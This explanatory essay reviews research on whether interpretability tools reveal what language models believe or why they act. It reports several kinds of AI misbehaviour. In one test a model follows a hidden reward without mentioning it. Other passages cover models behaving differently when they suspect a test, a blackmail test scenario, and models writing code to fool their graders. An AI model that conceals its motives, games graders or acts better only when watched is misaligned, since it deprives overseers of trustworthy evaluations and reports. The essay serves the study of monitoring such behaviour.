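The descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to check individual claims. All these tests concern claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text, so they can't show how often the descriptions are wrong about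 what the model itself is doing.

On five tasks with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one task, the score rose from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five, so these results don't show any gain over reading the text.

The researchers tested some descriptions by using them to edit the model's activations. In one prompt, the user asks for an odd number, but the instructions say that even numbers earn a reward. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, which did appear in the descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. This made the model give odd numbers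 more often than adding a random vector did. The result is evidence that the reconstructor can turn a statement about rewards into a useful edit. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because the edit might have worked even if the model had not been using the reward. The even answers also depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

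### A diagnosis that led to faulty training data

The most impressive case comes from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one example, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne", so the mention of vodka doesn't seem to explain the reply.

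The researchers looked at five such conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions referred to that language well before the model began its answer, and almost never to any other foreign language. The model seemed to have inferred from very weak cues that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a foreign prompt translated into English with an untranslated answer, and they later found training data like this.

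The verbalizer has no influence on whether a training file contains such examples, so finding them is much better evidence than a description that merely sounds plausible. We still need to know how much the descriptions contributed to finding them.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this by describing the behaviour, but not its cause, to two Claude models whose training ended before the discovery became public. They asked each model ten times for its five best explanations. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the faulty data as its first guess nine times. Claude Opus 4.5 did so three times, and included it in its first three guesses six times. For three other cases from the same work, the published explanation was among the first three guesses at least eight times out of ten.

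So a baseline observer could have suggested the right cause without reading any activations. But a list of five guesses usually contains several wrong ones, and someone still has to decide which to investigate. The descriptions may have helped with that decision, since they pointed to a persistent belief about the user's language. Researchers could measure this by counting the wrong leads an investigator follows with and without the descriptions.

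### Reading a belief that nobody can check

Developers test models in invented situations, and the tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better than usual. Some models write that they suspect a test, but a model might suspect one without saying so. Nobody can look up what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not compare the readings with a correct answer. Instead, they made three changes that should strengthen or weaken the model's belief that it was being tested, and checked whether the readings changed in the same direction.

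For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had another model grade the 50 descriptions. If any description referred to a test, they counted the whole transcript as showing awareness.

| Change | Result | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Compare tests with ordinary use | More than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 tests, against 4% of ordinary coding sessions | The verbalizer may recognise the style of a test, whatever the model concluded |
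| Push activations towards or away from "this is a test" | The readings rose or fell as expected on all six tests | The researchers planted the state, so this shows only that the instrument can detect it |
| Rewrite test prompts to be more realistic | Awareness was the same or lower on all 11 tests, though some differences were within noise | The rewriting also removes wording that would suggest a test to any reader |

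On seven of the ten tests in the first row, the model never wrote that it suspected a test, so the readings add information that a search for explicit statements would miss. But a person could judge from the prompt how much each situation looks like a test, and this stronger baseline might produce the first and last results without using any activations.

The percentages also depend on the number of tokens described. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 50 descriptions per transcript would falsely flag about 5% of transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings only to compare conditions, and they don't claim that a reading of 20% means the model suspects a test 20% of the time. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the readings clearly missed suspicion that the model had put in writing. They showed awareness of being tested less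 often than the model's own writing did, and even descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

All three manipulations concern the belief itself, which we still cannot observe. We can check whether the model behaves differently once the situation looks real. If the readings predicted better than a careful reader in which transcripts the behavior would change, they would be useful even without direct access to the belief.

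### Three tools that added nothing to the transcript

Karvonen and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on a large scale. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies to real user messages and other prompts, then edits the prompts to find out what causes it. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing the function below:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

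Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. With max = 10 and min = 2, the result can be anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 replies. The input names caused the mistake, which appeared in only 1 of 30 replies when the investigators renamed the two inputs a and b.

Each such edit has a checkable outcome. The researchers wrote claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They kept true claims where the actual change was at least 50 points and false claims where it was at most 15. The false claims were plausible because the investigator had thought each edit promising enough to try.

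Claude Opus 4.8 then read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In other runs it could also use one of three tools up to five times:

- An activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about an activation.
- A natural language autoencoder.
- A sparse autoencoder with a written description for each item.

The researchers chose these tools because each had helped uncover the hidden behaviour of fine-tuned models, but none helped here. They measured how often the predictor ranked a true claim above a false one, with and without each tool, on 1,294 claims about Gemma. The differences ranged from −1.2 to +0.4 percentage points over all the settings tried, and none was distinguishable from zero. The result was similar for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

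This null result is more credible because Karvonen co-wrote the paper on activation oracles and his three co-authors helped to develop natural language autoencoders. They also tried to make the tools work, partly by leaving another AI model to improve the prompts and settings overnight.

The tools did change the predictor's answers. For the function above, according to one description, Gemma was probably generating a number between min and max, which correctly pointed to the names. But other outputs missed the cause or were misleading, which cancelled out the benefit. Almost all the outputs mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript usually showed these anyway. The predictor needed the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's outputs explicitly gave a cause and its effect for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour.

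This also suggests why the same tools do well on fine-tuned models, where an auditor can look for traces of narrow training. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is already in the text and does not stand out.

Karvonen and colleagues discuss the test's limits. They allowed the tools only to read activations, because editing the prompt or the activations would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. Some effects may be impossible to predict in advance, so nobody knows how much better the predictions could have been. The result also doesn't show whether the activations lack the causal connection or the tools failed to find it.

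In a blog post about the paper, Karvonen and colleagues say that most of the behaviours were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. Developers mainly use these tools on more complicated behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool the program that grades it. They also tend to ask what a model believed, which the new test doesn't measure directly. But claims about belief often imply a cause. A description saying that a model thought it had permission for a risky action is reassuring because it suggests the model would not have acted without that belief. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive, and they note that most case studies in developers' safety reports do not compare the tools with simply reading the transcript.

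The predictor was also a much stronger model than the ones under study. Gain depends on the observer, as the parity example showed, so a weaker predictor might have benefited. But a strong predictor is the relevant baseline for developers, because they already have one.

Karvonen and colleagues also used their data to repeat Binder and colleagues' cross-prediction test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. After training, each model predicted how edits would affect the other model as accurately as that model predicted the effects on itself, so there was no sign of privileged access.

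### A test with a criterion fixed in advance

CHIVE is about why a model did something. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tests whether a model represents an option it rejects. Sion gave Gemma-4-31B small puzzles where it had to choose between two paths, A and B. Each path led to a reward through several states with meaningless names. The answer was a single letter, so the model's output never mentioned the states on the path it rejected.

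Sion first planned to have a probe read the final state on the rejected path. In all 300 trial puzzles, that state had the lowest reward in the prompt, so anyone could have found it by comparing the rewards. He changed the target to the second state on the path, which the probe had to pick from six candidates.

He fixed the probe, the baselines and the criterion for success before opening the test data, and used the test data only once. The puzzles came in pairs that differed along the rejected path. A pair counted as correct only if the probe was right on both puzzles, so random guessing would succeed 2.8% of the time (1/36). One baseline used seven simple features of the text and the model's choice, without following the paths from state to state.

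On 293 pairs, the probe scored 0.020 and a baseline that used a few features of the text scored 0.195, so the probe clearly failed the test. A comparison with chance alone would have made a probe score of 0.10 look like a discovery, even though the baseline scored higher.

The probe could not find even the states on the chosen path, which were printed in the prompt, so its failure on rejected options did not show that the model ignores them. The probe represented each candidate by the model's input embeddings for its name, and a meaningless name carries no information about where a state belongs. When Sion instead used the model's activations where it read each name, the score on development data rose to 0.688.

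The probe may have achieved this apparent success by reading only the path that the model chose. Each puzzle had only two states at the second step, one on each path, so anyone who can identify the state on the chosen path can find the rejected one by elimination. A control that did this scored 0.818, which is better than the probe.

More data would not have solved this problem, so Sion redesigned the puzzles. The rejected path now split into two branches, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the paired puzzle swapped the two. In the main version, the probe's information about the candidates was numerically identical in both puzzles. A probe that used only the candidates and the model's choice would therefore give the same answer to both and be right exactly half the time.

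Sion also had to correct the chance level. He had assumed that a probe with no information would get both puzzles in a pair right 25% of the time. But the correct answers in a pair differ, so an uninformed probe whose two answers always differ gets either both right or both wrong, and succeeds on half the pairs. He therefore scored each puzzle separately, against a chance level of 50%.

With enough data, the new probe passed two checks on the chosen path. It identified the first state from 12 candidates with 0.886 accuracy and the continuation with 0.756 accuracy. For the rejected path it scored 0.521, which was indistinguishable from chance. The score was 0.703 when the model read the swapped rules before the names, but the activations for the names could then contain the answer.

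Sion presents the later results as exploratory. He ran no new confirmatory test, because one with 600 groups of puzzles would have detected an effect of about 0.02 only about 35% of the time. The work is a single-author preprint on one model and one kind of puzzle, and the model might represent rejected paths in a form that this probe can't read. The preprint establishes more firmly that a correct reading of an unseen option can come entirely from an option that everyone can see.

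### Chess ideas that experts did not have

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the correct answer or could soon find it. This is harder when the model is better at the task than any person. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or advice, and plays far better than the best human players. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find chess ideas in AlphaZero that people lack, and to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

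They treated a concept as a direction v in a layer's activations and searched for the simplest suitable one:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to constraints from AlphaZero's play

‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero. Nobody had to name the concept first. The constraints came from the network and from its search through possible moves, so a concept could describe a plan as well as a single position.

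Most directions found this way would be familiar or useless, so the researchers filtered them twice. To test for novelty, they compared the activations from AlphaZero's games with those from human games and kept concepts that the human games did not account for. To test for usefulness, they checked whether a concept could help another AI system that did not already have it. This second test measures a gain over a baseline, and the observer is another network.

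They then turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the king's side of the board by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup the pieces on the other side. The grandmasters first tried puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves in examples of the same concepts, then tried new puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying the examples.

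The grandmasters who served as the baseline were among the best chess players in the world, and they still improved. This is strong evidence that AlphaZero's play contains ideas they could learn from. It is less clear how much the activations contributed, because the grandmasters saw moves, not the directions that researchers used to choose which positions to group together. To isolate that contribution, researchers could teach another set of grandmasters with the same number of surprising AlphaZero moves, chosen without the concepts. With only four players, practice at this kind of puzzle might also explain part of the improvement.

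The score counted agreement with AlphaZero, so it would also have rewarded copying a bad habit. This matters less in chess than elsewhere, since AlphaZero's results show that it plays well. In medicine or science, researchers would need to measure an outside outcome, such as whether patients recover.

### Comparing the kinds of evidence

These cases rest on four kinds of evidence, and each can mislead in its own way.

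| Evidence | What it helps to exclude | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction made before looking | Choosing a label or criterion to fit the result | Everyone may have expected the result |
| A surprise that researchers later confirm | A reading that repeats its makers' beliefs | People remember the hits and forget the misses |
| Agreement between instruments | A fault in one instrument | The instruments may share the fault |
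| A gain over a baseline observer | A reading that repeats the prompt | The baseline may be weak |

An advance prediction is most informative when rival theories would predict something else. Belief-state geometry met this standard well, since few other theories would predict a particular fractal. Sion's criterion instead kept him from treating a failure as a success, but passing it would have been informative only because the baselines were good.

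To judge a surprising finding, readers need to know how many other leads failed. Finding faulty training data is convincing if the researchers followed up three suggestions from the descriptions, but less so if they followed up three hundred. Case studies rarely report that number. It also helps to ask a baseline observer for guesses before anyone confirms the answer. Karvonen and colleagues made this kind of comparison afterwards, with the older Claude models.

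Agreement between two instruments is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same errors. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 64/68 of the time, or 94%. If they always make the same errors, agreement adds nothing, and they are still right 80% of the time.

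Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions generally agreed with sparse autoencoders, but both methods learn by reconstructing a model's activations, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. A better example is a case where Claude Opus 4.6 had to report a tool's answer to a calculation. The tool returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which, unlike the descriptions, estimates how strongly internal features affect a particular output. The graph also showed the model relying more on its own earlier answer than on the tool's. Even so, both older Claude models gave this explanation as their first guess every time, without seeing results from either method.

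The most direct evidence that a reading adds knowledge is a gain over a baseline, meaning that people predict better with the reading than without it. Measuring that gain requires an outcome that someone can check, but developers most want these instruments for questions that don't have one. For those questions, the best substitute is probably to validate the instrument on similar questions with checkable answers, as CHIVE tries to do. Investigators can also write down what they conclude from the transcript before they run the instrument, so that others can see which conclusions came from the activations.
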